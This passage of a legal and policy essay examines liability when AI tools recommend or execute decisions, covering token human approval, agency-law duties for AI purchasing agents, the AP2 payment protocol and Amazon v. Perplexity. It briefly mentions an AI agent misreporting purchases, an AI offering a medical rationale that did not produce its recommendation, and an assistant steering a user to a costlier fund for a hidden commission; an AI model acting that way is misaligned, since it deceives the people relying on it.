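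That objection is correct about causation but weaker against a presumption, which only decides who must produce evidence. The bank, unlike Ana, can record what its officer read and when. The bigger problem with Standard 2 is that training, authority and access to the evidence make independent judgment possible but don't prove that it happened. The radiologists in the mammogram study met similar conditions, and wrong suggestions still often misled them. A note the officer writes before seeing the score is better evidence of independent judgment.

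### Separating influence from agreement

A bank could measure how much its software influences loan decisions by hiding the score from its officers in a random sample of cases. If they refused 97% of low-scoring applicants when they could see the score and 60% when they could not, showing the score would have raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points.

influence = 97% − 60% = 37 percentage points

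The 97% figure alone resembles the evidence in the SCHUFA case, but it overstates the score's effect, because most of those applicants would have been refused anyway. The 37-point difference is much better evidence that the score affects outcomes, though not that it affected Ana's. If officers refused 96% without seeing the score, Crenshaw's objection would be strong.

None of the rules described here requires this test. Banks have a reason not to run it voluntarily, because the results might be the best evidence against them. A presumption partly offsets that incentive, because a bank that has measured nothing has less evidence to rebut it with.

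### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

Colorado also requires courts to allocate relative fault between the company that built the tool (the developer) and the one that used it (the deployer), but only in lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination laws. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended or marketed and the tool materially influenced the decision.

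If a court awarded a rejected tenant $50,000 and found the landlord 60% at fault and the developer 40%, the landlord's share would be $30,000 and the developer's $20,000. A contract that made the landlord cover the developer's share would generally be void, but both companies could still buy insurance.

For other violations, such as failing to explain a refusal, only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a business will usually get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

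### Replacing human judgment in California

California's privacy regulations set a higher threshold. Their rules on automated decisions, which businesses must also follow from January 1, 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business meets this threshold when it uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

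The technology industry group CCIA (2026) asked Colorado to raise its threshold, calling it "significantly lower" than California's. If a loan officer properly reviewed Ana's file, California's rules would not cover the bank's software, even if the score had tipped the decision. In Colorado, the bank might still have to explain how the score affected the decision.

An officer who clicked "Decline" after two seconds would fail California's test, which requires actual analysis, but the failure would be hard to detect. A bank that believes, or pretends to believe, that its officers are involved has no reason to send Ana the notice that California requires before using such technology. It also would not offer her the choice of opting out or appealing to a human reviewer, and she might never learn that there was a score she could ask about.

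### The software vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the further question of whether a developer can be liable when its customer makes the hiring decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was turned down every time. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

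Federal job discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. As alleged, its software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just mechanically applying the employers' criteria. Lin indicated that the maker of a spreadsheet would not become an agent just because an employer used it to sort applicants.

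Mobley's best detail was that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., when a human recruiter was unlikely to be reading applications. Timing would be less helpful as evidence if the software only ranked applicants and recruiters rejected them. But if 1,000 people apply and a recruiter opens only the top 50 applications, the ranking has in practice determined 950 rejections, even if the recruiter sends the emails.

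In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring this type of age claim, which relies on a policy's unequal effects rather than on proof of intent. No court appears to have decided whether the software discriminated. Workday denies that it did and says employers control their own hiring decisions.

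Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination regulations have defined an automated-decision system as one that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. A recruiter's approval therefore would not take a tool outside these rules, though an applicant would still have to prove discrimination. The rules also define an employer's agent to include someone who screens applicants on the employer's behalf, even when the screening is done through such a system.

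### Recommended rents

Landlords and hotels also buy price recommendations that they are free to reject. If competitors all follow the same software's recommendations, prices may rise as though the competitors had agreed to raise them. Federal antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so influence on prices is not enough to establish a violation without such an agreement.

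In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests of Las Vegas hotels claimed that pricing software had led the hotels to overcharge, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them. On appeal, the guests no longer relied on an agreement among the hotels, only on each hotel's agreement to license the software. The court saw these licenses as ordinary purchases that did not restrain competition. The hotels did not have to accept the recommended prices, and the guests did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

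The U.S. Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, differed on the second point. The department alleged in 2024 that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the department alleged that the software made accepting easier than refusing and that RealPage's pricing advisors pressed landlords to comply.

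RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. It agreed not to use competitors' private data when calculating a landlord's recommended rent, and to train its models on private data only if that data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that had discouraged rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Landlords and other defendants had agreed to pay more than $140 million in a separate class action by renters.

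The settlement deals with the data behind a recommendation, so a landlord's approval hardly matters. A manager who carefully considers each recommended rent is still acting on rivals' private data if the software has used it. High acceptance rates can help show that landlords gave up independent pricing, but alone they don't prove it, since a landlord might accept nearly every recommendation because the software prices well.

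California and New York have gone further. Since January 2026, California has prohibited anyone from coercing a business into adopting a price recommended by software that uses competitors' data and serves two or more businesses. New York prohibits software companies from knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing software that coordinates rents. Landlords can also be liable if they follow the software's recommendations when setting rents. RealPage sued to block the New York law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

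### Clinical software that a doctor can check

Medical regulation, by contrast, treats software more lightly when a human can check its recommendations. Under a 2016 federal law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so its developer does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or certain test signals. It must use medical information to support a professional's decisions about a patient, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. Software for patients, such as a chatbot that advises the public, cannot qualify.

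The FDA read this exemption narrowly in 2022. It warned about automation bias and said that software giving one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, would generally be a device. In January 2026, it relaxed that position and said it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions remain a problem for developers because a doctor may have no time to review the reasoning.

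A developer can show that it meets the review condition through the software's design and labeling, for example by describing the data behind a recommendation and the software's known limits. It does not have to show that doctors read this information or use it to catch errors, so the software would keep its exemption even if a doctor accepted every recommendation without checking it. An AI system might also give a plausible medical reason that did not produce its recommendation, and then even a conscientious doctor would not be reviewing the recommendation's actual basis.

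The two American approaches can leave a gap. Colorado exempts most health-care providers in the state from its main duties, except in employment decisions, and separately exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. A Colorado hospital could therefore use software that the FDA does not regulate for a treatment decision that the state law mostly does not cover. The hospital would still have to give patients a general notice that it uses such technology, and patients could still sue for malpractice.

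### The thresholds compared

| Law | How much the recommendation must matter | Main evidence | Effect of a token approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It is the whole decision, or a lender draws strongly on an outside score | Refusal rates after poor scores; the reviewer's real authority | Does not help the outside scorer; should not help a bank that scores applicants itself |
| EU AI Act | It could materially influence the outcome; profiling always counts | The provider's documents about the system's purpose | Little, because classification comes before use |
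| Colorado law | More than trivial, and it affects the outcome | A matching outcome, then the business's rebuttal | May succeed if the file looks thorough |
| California privacy rules | It replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Whether the reviewer understood and analyzed the case | Fails the test but is hard to detect |
| Federal job discrimination law, as applied to Workday | The vendor does screening that employers delegated to it | Rejection times; selection rates by group | Does not excuse the employer; may help the vendor |
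| Federal antitrust law | It is part of an unlawful agreement | Shared data, contracts, acceptance rates | Little, if competitors pooled private data |
| FDA exemption | A professional can review its basis | Design and labeling | Does not affect the exemption |

A business can most easily use token human approval to avoid a legal rule when the rule depends on what the reviewer thought, because training and authority are easier to document than thought. This is hardest when the rule depends on something the reviewer doesn't control, such as SCHUFA's scoring or the data used to recommend a rent.

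Regulators who want to rely on human review could ask for evidence that is harder to fake. Logs can record whether an officer opened Ana's tax returns and how long the decision took. An employer could also insert deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did when it planted a dangerous command among routine approval requests. Colorado already requires businesses to keep records demonstrating compliance for three years, but it does not specifically require these logs.

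## The duties of an agent that acts

If Ana had hired a person to buy the fund for her, agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, would apply. It would make the purchase hers but also give her claims against the person who made it. An AI that places orders does a similar job, so those claims are a natural benchmark for what its provider might owe. Some exist only because the agent acted, while others would make as much sense against someone who only advised.

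### What a human agent owes

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Suppose Ana hires Ben, a human buyer, and tells him to put $50,000 into an index fund that charges no more than 0.5% a year. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of agency law, sets out Ben's duties to her.

Ana's agent must stay within his authority, which covers only what he reasonably believes she wants, given what she has told him. He must obey her lawful instructions, even if he thinks 0.5% is too strict. He must use the care and competence normal for such work. He must be loyal, so he cannot take a commission from the fund's seller unless Ana knows about it and agrees. He must also tell her anything he knows or should know that matters to her decision, such as the existence of the 0.1% fund.

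The core of a fiduciary duty is loyalty, which means putting the other person's interests first in the matter they have entrusted to the fiduciary. This separates Ben from an ordinary salesperson, who can pursue a profit at the customer's expense as long as he doesn't deceive them. A lawyer who only advises a client owes loyalty too, so a person can be a fiduciary without acting for someone.

A disloyal agent may have to hand over what he gained, even if the principal lost nothing. In *Tarnowski v. Resop* (1952), a buyer hired an agent to investigate and negotiate the purchase of a jukebox business. The agent recommended it after a superficial investigation and secretly took $2,000 from the sellers. The buyer had already sued the sellers successfully, but Minnesota's supreme court held that he could also recover the $2,000 from the agent. If Ben had taken the $500 secretly, Ana could claim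 it even if the 2% fund had done well.

### How a purchase binds the principal

Ben's purchase binds Ana if he had authority to make it. That authority can be actual, which comes from what Ana told Ben, or apparent, which comes from what she led the seller to believe. If she gave the seller a letter that named Ben as her buyer and mentioned no limit on charges, the seller could probably hold her to a purchase of the 2% fund. She would then have to recover her loss from Ben. If he had neither kind, the purchase would not bind her, and he might have to compensate the seller for claiming authority he lacked.

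Ana could also ratify an unauthorized purchase, which means adopting it afterwards. The law then treats it as if she had authorized it from the start. She can ratify through her conduct, for example by keeping the fund and collecting its dividends, but normally only if she knows the important facts. If nobody has told her about the 2% charge, keeping the fund is weak evidence that she accepted it.

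Ratification usually also ends the principal's claim against the agent for exceeding his authority, but not when the principal ratifies to avoid a loss. If Ana keeps the 2% fund only because leaving would cost her $2,500, she can still sue Ben.

### Who owes these duties when an AI buys

An "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person. A comment in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But Ana and the provider both use the assistant in some way, and what Ana can claim depends on which of them counts as the user.

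If the assistant is Ana's instrument, she bought the fund herself using a complicated tool. The purchase binds her, and nobody owes her loyalty or obedience. She would have to rely on her contract with the provider and on the negligence and product claims already described. If the assistant is the provider's instrument, the provider owes her the same duties Ben would.

The provider will probably state in its terms of service that it is not Ana's agent. Courts look at the facts as well as such labels, so Ana could point out that the provider offered to buy things for her, ran the assistant on its own computers and let her direct it. The provider would reply that it had licensed software to millions of people and never agreed to act for any of them. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, advise companies that offer purchasing agents to think carefully about which role they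 want, because becoming a customer's legal agent brings fiduciary duties.

### Electronic agents and the right to undo an error

Two American laws use "agent" in a third sense, to mean a program, and neither makes the program a fiduciary. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law of 1999, defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting an action or responding to messages wholly or partly without human review. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents people from escaping a contract just because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

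Under section 10(2) of UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the result if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly report it, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from what she received. A contract cannot take this right away. According to Stern and Greenwood, every state except New York has enacted UETA. E-SIGN contains no equivalent right.

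Suppose Ana wants one $30 mug but types "100" into a shop's automated checkout, which charges her $3,000 without asking her to confirm. She can cancel the order and return the mugs unused. She loses that right if the checkout first shows her "100 mugs, $3,000" and she clicks "Confirm", since UETA's official comments give a confirmation screen as an example of a sufficient opportunity to correct an error. She would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake and show, among other things, that the shop had reason to know of her mistake or that enforcing the order would be unconscionable. If she can't, the $2,970 loss falls on her instead of the shop.

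The law is less clear when Ana asks for one mug and her own assistant orders 100. Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) as letting customers reverse a purchase if the assistant gave them no way to correct it. But the section covers an error "made by the individual", and here the assistant made the error. The shop could also argue that it had no control over what the assistant showed her. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the law on such errors is largely untested.

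A confirmation screen also helps the assistant's provider. Stern and Greenwood see a strong argument for ratification when a customer could have corrected an order but did not, because the customer has arguably adopted it. Approval before a purchase is authority rather than ratification, which comes afterwards, but either would weaken a complaint that the assistant had exceeded its instructions. The argument should cover only what the screen shows, so it would not apply to a charge that the screen leaves out.

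Section 10(2) depends only on whether the system offered a chance to correct the error, regardless of whether people use such chances. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command placed among routine requests, so a confirmation screen can change who bears the loss without preventing many mistakes.

The right would not help Ana in any case, because she bought the fund she meant to buy and section 10(2) does not cover poor choices. UETA also excludes transactions to the extent that the Uniform Commercial Code's article on investment securities governs them.

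### When a payment counts as authorized

Payment law raises a narrower question than agency law, because a bank needs to know only whether the customer authorized the payment, not whether the purchase was wise. If Ana clicks "Buy", she has authorized the payment.

When the AI pays by itself, who bears the loss depends partly on the payment method. Under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and most consumer bank transfers, a transfer is unauthorized if another person starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. But under the official interpretation of the rules, if a customer gives a relative or co-worker her card and permission to use it, and that person exceeds the permission, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. If a bank applied the same rule to an assistant that Ana had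 given her card details, the bank would not have to refund her for the 100 mugs.

Credit cards offer more protection. Federal law limits the customer's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use by someone with apparent authority counts as authorized, so the limit might not cover purchases by an assistant with permission to shop. The rules on unauthorized use also refer to use by a "person" other than the customer. If an AI is only a tool, a bank could argue that Ana made the payment herself. Customers can separately dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or did not match the agreement.

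European Union law requires the payer to consent to a payment in the agreed form. For most online payments, the code that proves the payer's identity must also be tied to a particular amount and payee. If the payer denies authorizing a payment, a record that somebody used the security procedure is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized it. That rule helps the customer when a program pays without permission, but not when the customer knowingly approves a bad purchase.

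### What the user signs in AP2

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is designed to show whether a user has authorized an AI's purchase. Lumar (2026), a software company that tracks such standards, reports that AP2 passed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026 and had no verified production use by outside companies as of late July.

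The protocol relies on "mandates", which are digitally signed records that reveal any later change. A checkout mandate records what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate records the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. When the user is present, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase goes roughly as follows:

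1. The user asks for something, and the shopping agent assembles a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the checkout, committing itself to those items at that price.
3. The agent gets the user's payment options and drafts both mandates.
4. A "trusted surface", which must run on ordinary code and not a language model, shows the mandates to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
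5. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart and starts the payment.
7. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The trusted surface matters because the agent might misreport what it is buying. The merchant has signed the cart, and a digital fingerprint of that cart links the two mandates, so the agent cannot swap the item after the user approves it.

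When the user will be absent, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks she wants to buy. She then signs "open" mandates, which set limits instead of naming a final purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists possible limits on the amount, total budget, payee, card, payment date and number of repeat payments. The checkout mandate can also list acceptable items and merchants. The agent later finds a purchase that fits and signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the limits. In the documentation's sample data, the user allows up to $200 for one model of sneaker from one merchant, the permission lasts an hour, and the agent pays $199. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to return and confirm.

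| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | The exact items, merchant, total and card | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| What the record supports | The user approved this purchase | The purchase stayed within the limits |
| What it leaves open | Whether she understood it, and why the agent chose it | The same, and whether the limits expressed what she wanted |

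The parties can retrieve these records in a dispute, perhaps months later, as UCP's *AP2 Mandates* notes. The protocol does not determine who wins the dispute. It also allows the provider to sign for the user with its own key. The signature then shows that the provider reported her approval, which is much weaker evidence if she is suing the provider.

If Ana bought her fund this way, the mandates would be useful for checking authority and obedience, such as whether the assistant had paid the wrong seller or spent $60,000 instead of $50,000. They would be of little use for checking loyalty or care, because none of the standard fields records which funds the assistant considered or who paid it a commission. If she had signed a limit of $50,000 and named the seller, the 2% fund would pass every check. Developers can define new limits, such as a maximum annual charge, but Ana would still need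 to know that charges were worth limiting.

Purchases through ChatGPT follow a similar pattern. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, an order is complete once the customer clicks "Buy". ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced for some American subscribers on November 13, 2026, lets an AI agent pay with a saved card. According to OpenAI's Filipino-language release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user first reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent and the merchant never see the real card number. Customers also keep their card's protections for qualifying disputes. The AI executes the payment, but by approving it, the user takes on most of the responsibility she would have had if she had paid herself.

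### Amazon v. Perplexity

A federal appeals court is considering who is acting when an AI agent shops for a user. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), but the Ninth Circuit paused the order during the appeal.

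On August 4, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue as one of first impression, meaning no earlier decision had settled it. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon through the assistant, because the statute applies to whoever gains access and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

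The judges ruled narrowly and expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for those customers if Perplexity is not liable. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what a provider does to help, since a company that helps enough might become the legally relevant actor.

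Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and Muse users began seeing a notice that unauthorized agents violate Amazon's terms (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and respect a store's decision not to take part, and compares them to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint.

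If courts extended the tool reasoning to purchases, Ana would be worse off even when the AI placed the order, because the order would count as her act. But the judges were interpreting a statute about computer access, and did not consider whether a company that offers to buy things for people owes them loyalty.

### Ana's case, duty by duty

The table assumes that a court treats the provider as Ana's legal agent when its AI places the order, with or without her approval. If the AI only prepares the order, a court might still find that the provider had agreed to act for her, but that is harder to argue.

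| Duty | AI buys on its own | AI buys after Ana approves | AI only prepares the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes: it must stay within the limits she set | Yes: it may buy only what she approved | Hardly applies, because it cannot commit her money |
| Obedience | Yes: it must follow her instructions on price and type of fund | Yes: it must place the order as approved | Limited: a wrong draft has no effect until she clicks |
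| Loyalty | Yes: no $500 commission without her informed consent | Yes: the same | Not automatically, but could apply equally |
| Care | Yes: it must compare funds competently | Yes: the same | Possibly, under negligence law; could apply equally |
| Disclosure | Yes: it must tell her about the commission and the cheaper fund | Yes: before she approves | Not automatically, but could apply equally |

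The duties to act within one's authority and to obey instructions depend on the power to execute decisions. They protect a principal from someone who can spend her money or sign a contract in her name, and an assistant that only prepares an order can do neither. Ana's click gives her most of the same protection, because she can stop an order she does not want.

The duties of loyalty, care and disclosure concern why the assistant chose the fund, how well it compared the alternatives and what it told her. The assistant does all of this before anyone places the order. Investment law already imposes versions of these duties on firms that only recommend. Agency law can do so too, as the jukebox buyer's case shows, but only if the adviser has agreed to act for the customer.

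In the last column, Ana would have a claim to the $500 under agency law only if she could prove that the provider had agreed to act for her. She may not see how this column differs from the one before it, because she clicks the same button in both.

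## Whether a facilitator should owe the same duties

A legislature could remove that difference by making providers owe loyalty, care and disclosure whenever their AI recommends a purchase, whoever places the order. In this section, "equal duties" means that rule. The rule would not make the provider pay for every purchase Ana regrets, since a human agent who bought the fund for her would not have to do so either.

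The obvious objection is that Ana chose the fund herself. Philosophers and legal theorists have long argued about how one person's choice affects another's responsibility, but mostly in cases where somebody helps a criminal. Ana's case is unusual because she both received the help and lost the money.

### Free and informed choices

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that an earlier party is normally not responsible for harm caused by another person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act. Britain's highest court relied on them in *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), holding that a man who handed a drug user a syringe of heroin had not caused the user's death, because the user injected himself. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) objects that an addict craving the next dose is an odd example of someone choosing freely.

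Ana's click was free and probably deliberate, but she did not know about the cheaper fund or the commission. An English murder case, *Field* (2021), suggests that ignorance of another person's motive can matter. The defendant stood to inherit from a man and encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, intending to kill him. The victim knew what he was drinking but not why the defendant was offering it. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and compared the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

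*Novus Actus and Beyond* finds that comparison weak, because people do not usually drink with a companion for safety. The comparison fits Ana much better. She used the assistant because she expected it to find her a good fund, and the hidden commission made that less likely. Hart and Honoré's test would therefore not clear her provider, though it probably would if the order page had shown her the commission and the cheaper fund.

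### Whether one person can cause another's choice

In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, explains that the law treats helpers separately from people who cause harm because of a deep-rooted belief that "human actions cause, they are not caused". On this view, a helper is guilty because he intentionally joined in someone else's crime, not because he caused it.

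Kadish illustrates the belief with a father who lends his car to a reckless son who has never learned to drive. If the son kills someone, most people blame the father less. Kadish doubts that this is because the father's act was less likely to end in a death. A driver with bald tires who skids into a hitchhiker seems just as blameworthy even though the accident also required rain and a sudden freeze. Blame seems to lessen only when another person's decision is part of the chain of events. Kadish admits to not finding this distinction convincing "on a rational level" and suspects it is a product of evolution.

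Ana's loss is hard to see as entirely her own doing, because her choice probably had a cause outside herself. In the fund experiment, rewriting the chatbot's instructions changed what about half of the investors chose, although each was free to refuse.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, rejects Kadish's view. He argues that accomplices make a difference to the world by affecting what other people do. If someone hires a hit man, the killing is a consequence of the hiring, even though the hit man could have changed his mind. Gardner compares a change of mind to a change in the wind after someone throws a ball. Either could alter the result, but that doesn't show that the earlier act had no effect.

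Gardner still distinguishes the two roles. Only the hit man "kills", because one cannot kill through another killer, just as only Ana "buys". But "causing a loss" is a broader description. On Gardner's account, people can cause a death unless their contribution works through someone else's abnormal act. By analogy, the provider caused Ana's loss if following the recommendation was normal, and providers make recommendations so that people will follow them. The provider would then be responsible for its own wrong of steering her, and holding it responsible would not require a theory of complicity.

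Gardner also gives a practical reason why people usually owe less concern for other people's acts than for their own. They are generally better placed to prevent their own wrongs. But in Ana's case, the assistant could have prevented her mistake much more easily than she could.

A separate difficulty is that Ana might have bought the fund anyway. Gardner thinks someone who lends tools to a burglar can be complicit even if the burglar could have managed without them, as long as the tools helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a test that supports this, under which a factor contributes to a result if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it. If two fires reach a house together and either alone would have destroyed it, both count. Likewise, the recommendation could count even if an advertisement Ana saw the same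 day would have persuaded her by itself.

*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* makes the related argument that a party must have played some causal role in a harm to share responsibility for it, but that the harm need not have depended on that role. Moore also counts as an accomplice someone who only raises the chance of the harm. These arguments support blaming the provider, but they give less support to Ana's claim to compensation, because if she would have lost the same money anyway, the provider did not leave her worse off.

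### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. To assess a helper's blame, they multiply three factors: how bad the main wrong was, how responsible the helper was for helping, and how much the help contributed. A trivial contribution to a terrible wrong may therefore deserve little blame. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew that the help contributed to something wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds blame, but a helper can be complicit without it.

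Ana wronged nobody, so the provider cannot be complicit in her purchase. It could be complicit in the seller's conduct, if secretly paying an assistant's provider to steer savers is wrong. The provider deserves a large share of the blame for that wrong. Its assistant contributed a great deal by picking the fund and filling in the order, and the provider knew about the commission and wanted the sale. But the wrong is fairly small compared with those Lepora and Goodin had in mind, such as the crimes of the génocidaires who controlled Rwandan refugee camps where aid agencies worked.

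### The case for equal duties

If a provider owes more duties when its AI places an order than when it only recommends one, it can avoid the extra duties by adding a button for the user to confirm the order. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) warns that people given this kind of role can become liability shields. Tschider's main example is Tesla, whose manual told drivers to be ready to take over at any moment, even when using a feature called Full Self-Driving. Tesla blamed drivers for several crashes and won early trials, although in 2025 a Florida jury found it one-third responsible for a death.

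A button can also protect people, however. Even if adding one never reduced a provider's duties, the provider would still have a reason to add one that works, because it would prevent losses the provider might otherwise have to pay for. If Ana's button stopped only 13.6% of bad orders, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, 86.4% of the losses would remain, and the provider should get credit only for the losses prevented.

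Providers also know more than users. Tschider points out that house sellers often have to disclose hidden defects because buyers would struggle to find them, and argues that an AI company can usually reduce the risk more cheaply than its users can. But Ana knows more about her own life. She may need the money next year, or prefer a fund that avoids tobacco companies. That is a good reason to limit the provider's duty to what it knows or could learn by asking, but it does not excuse the provider for hiding a charge.

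Small faults add up when an assistant has many users. If 10,000 people followed the assistant's recommendation with $50,000 each, they would together pay about $9.5 million more in the first year than in the cheaper fund. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) makes the same point about health. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which comes to 630,000 of 900 million users.

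Scale multiplies benefits too, including the gains small investors made when the bank's chatbot recommended the better fund. Having many users is therefore a reason for a provider to check its recommendations carefully, because one correction helps everybody, but it does not mean the provider owes each user more.

The hidden commission is the best reason for equal duties. The $500 gives the provider the same motive to favor the 2% fund whether Ana or the AI places the order. Ana thought she was asking a neutral assistant. Her case differs from that of a shop, which can pay its sales staff commission without owing customers loyalty because shoppers know that a salesperson is selling. The provider could present its assistant as a salesperson, though fewer people would then ask it for advice.

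### The case against

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most weight to the user's freedom. Under the "Downstream Principle", whoever receives an offer and can refuse it is responsible for accepting it. The end user therefore has "final responsibility for using the entire chain of service". This approach shows respect for adults' ability to make their own decisions, and it avoids having to search a long chain of companies for somebody to blame.

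But a person can be free to refuse an offer without being able to judge it. Disclosure would give Ana more information and leave the decision to her, which respects her freedom better than silence does. Burgess also accepts that negligence in making an offer can shift the blame. The argument from autonomy is stronger against a rule requiring assistants to refuse to prepare risky orders for people who understand the risks.

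Liability could also make advice scarcer. A provider that fears lawsuits may tell people to consult a professional instead, and those who cannot afford one would lose most. The risk depends on what the rule requires. A provider might well stop discussing investments if it had to repay every loss, but it could continue at a modest cost if it had to compare charges and disclose commissions.

A similar objection concerns speech. People often want a frank answer, and a company worried about damages may train its model to be vague. Doctors and lawyers give frank advice while owing a duty of care, though they charge for the advice and carry insurance. Hilbert would also distinguish rules about how a company designs its system from rules about what a particular answer may contain. A ban on letting commissions influence recommendations is a design rule, and it leaves the model free to discuss any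 fund. The objection is stronger for a general chatbot whose provider earns nothing from the user's choice, because there is no hidden payment to regulate and most of the burden would fall on the advice itself.

The warning about innovation appears in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, an article in The Regulatory Review by Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that holding AI providers fully liable for all their output and its consequences "would probably bankrupt" them. Equal duties would be much less demanding, because a provider that was loyal, careful and open would not be liable for a bad result.

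Finally, a provider cannot foresee everything users will do. Kadish notes a traditional fear that people would hesitate over ordinary activities if they had to worry about what others might do as a result. He does not think this fear alone justifies a different rule for helpers, because the law already makes people answer for some risks they knowingly create. A sensible rule would cover only the uses a provider should expect. The provider should certainly expect Ana to buy what the assistant recommended, but it could hardly expect her to put her brother's trust money into the fund.

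### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent them at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent a loss whenever prevention costs less than the loss would.

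Solowey uses this idea against the FAIRR Act, a U.S. Senate bill that would make AI providers liable for users' securities violations unless they took reasonable preventive steps. Solowey's article in The Regulatory Review argues that a user can usually get legal advice on one known transaction more cheaply than a provider can guard against every possible violation. That compares the cost of the provider's whole program with one user's legal bill. A $2 million program that covers a million orders costs $2 an order, much less than an hour with a lawyer. Solowey's argument is stronger when a violation depends on facts that only the user knows, such as whether she has inside information.

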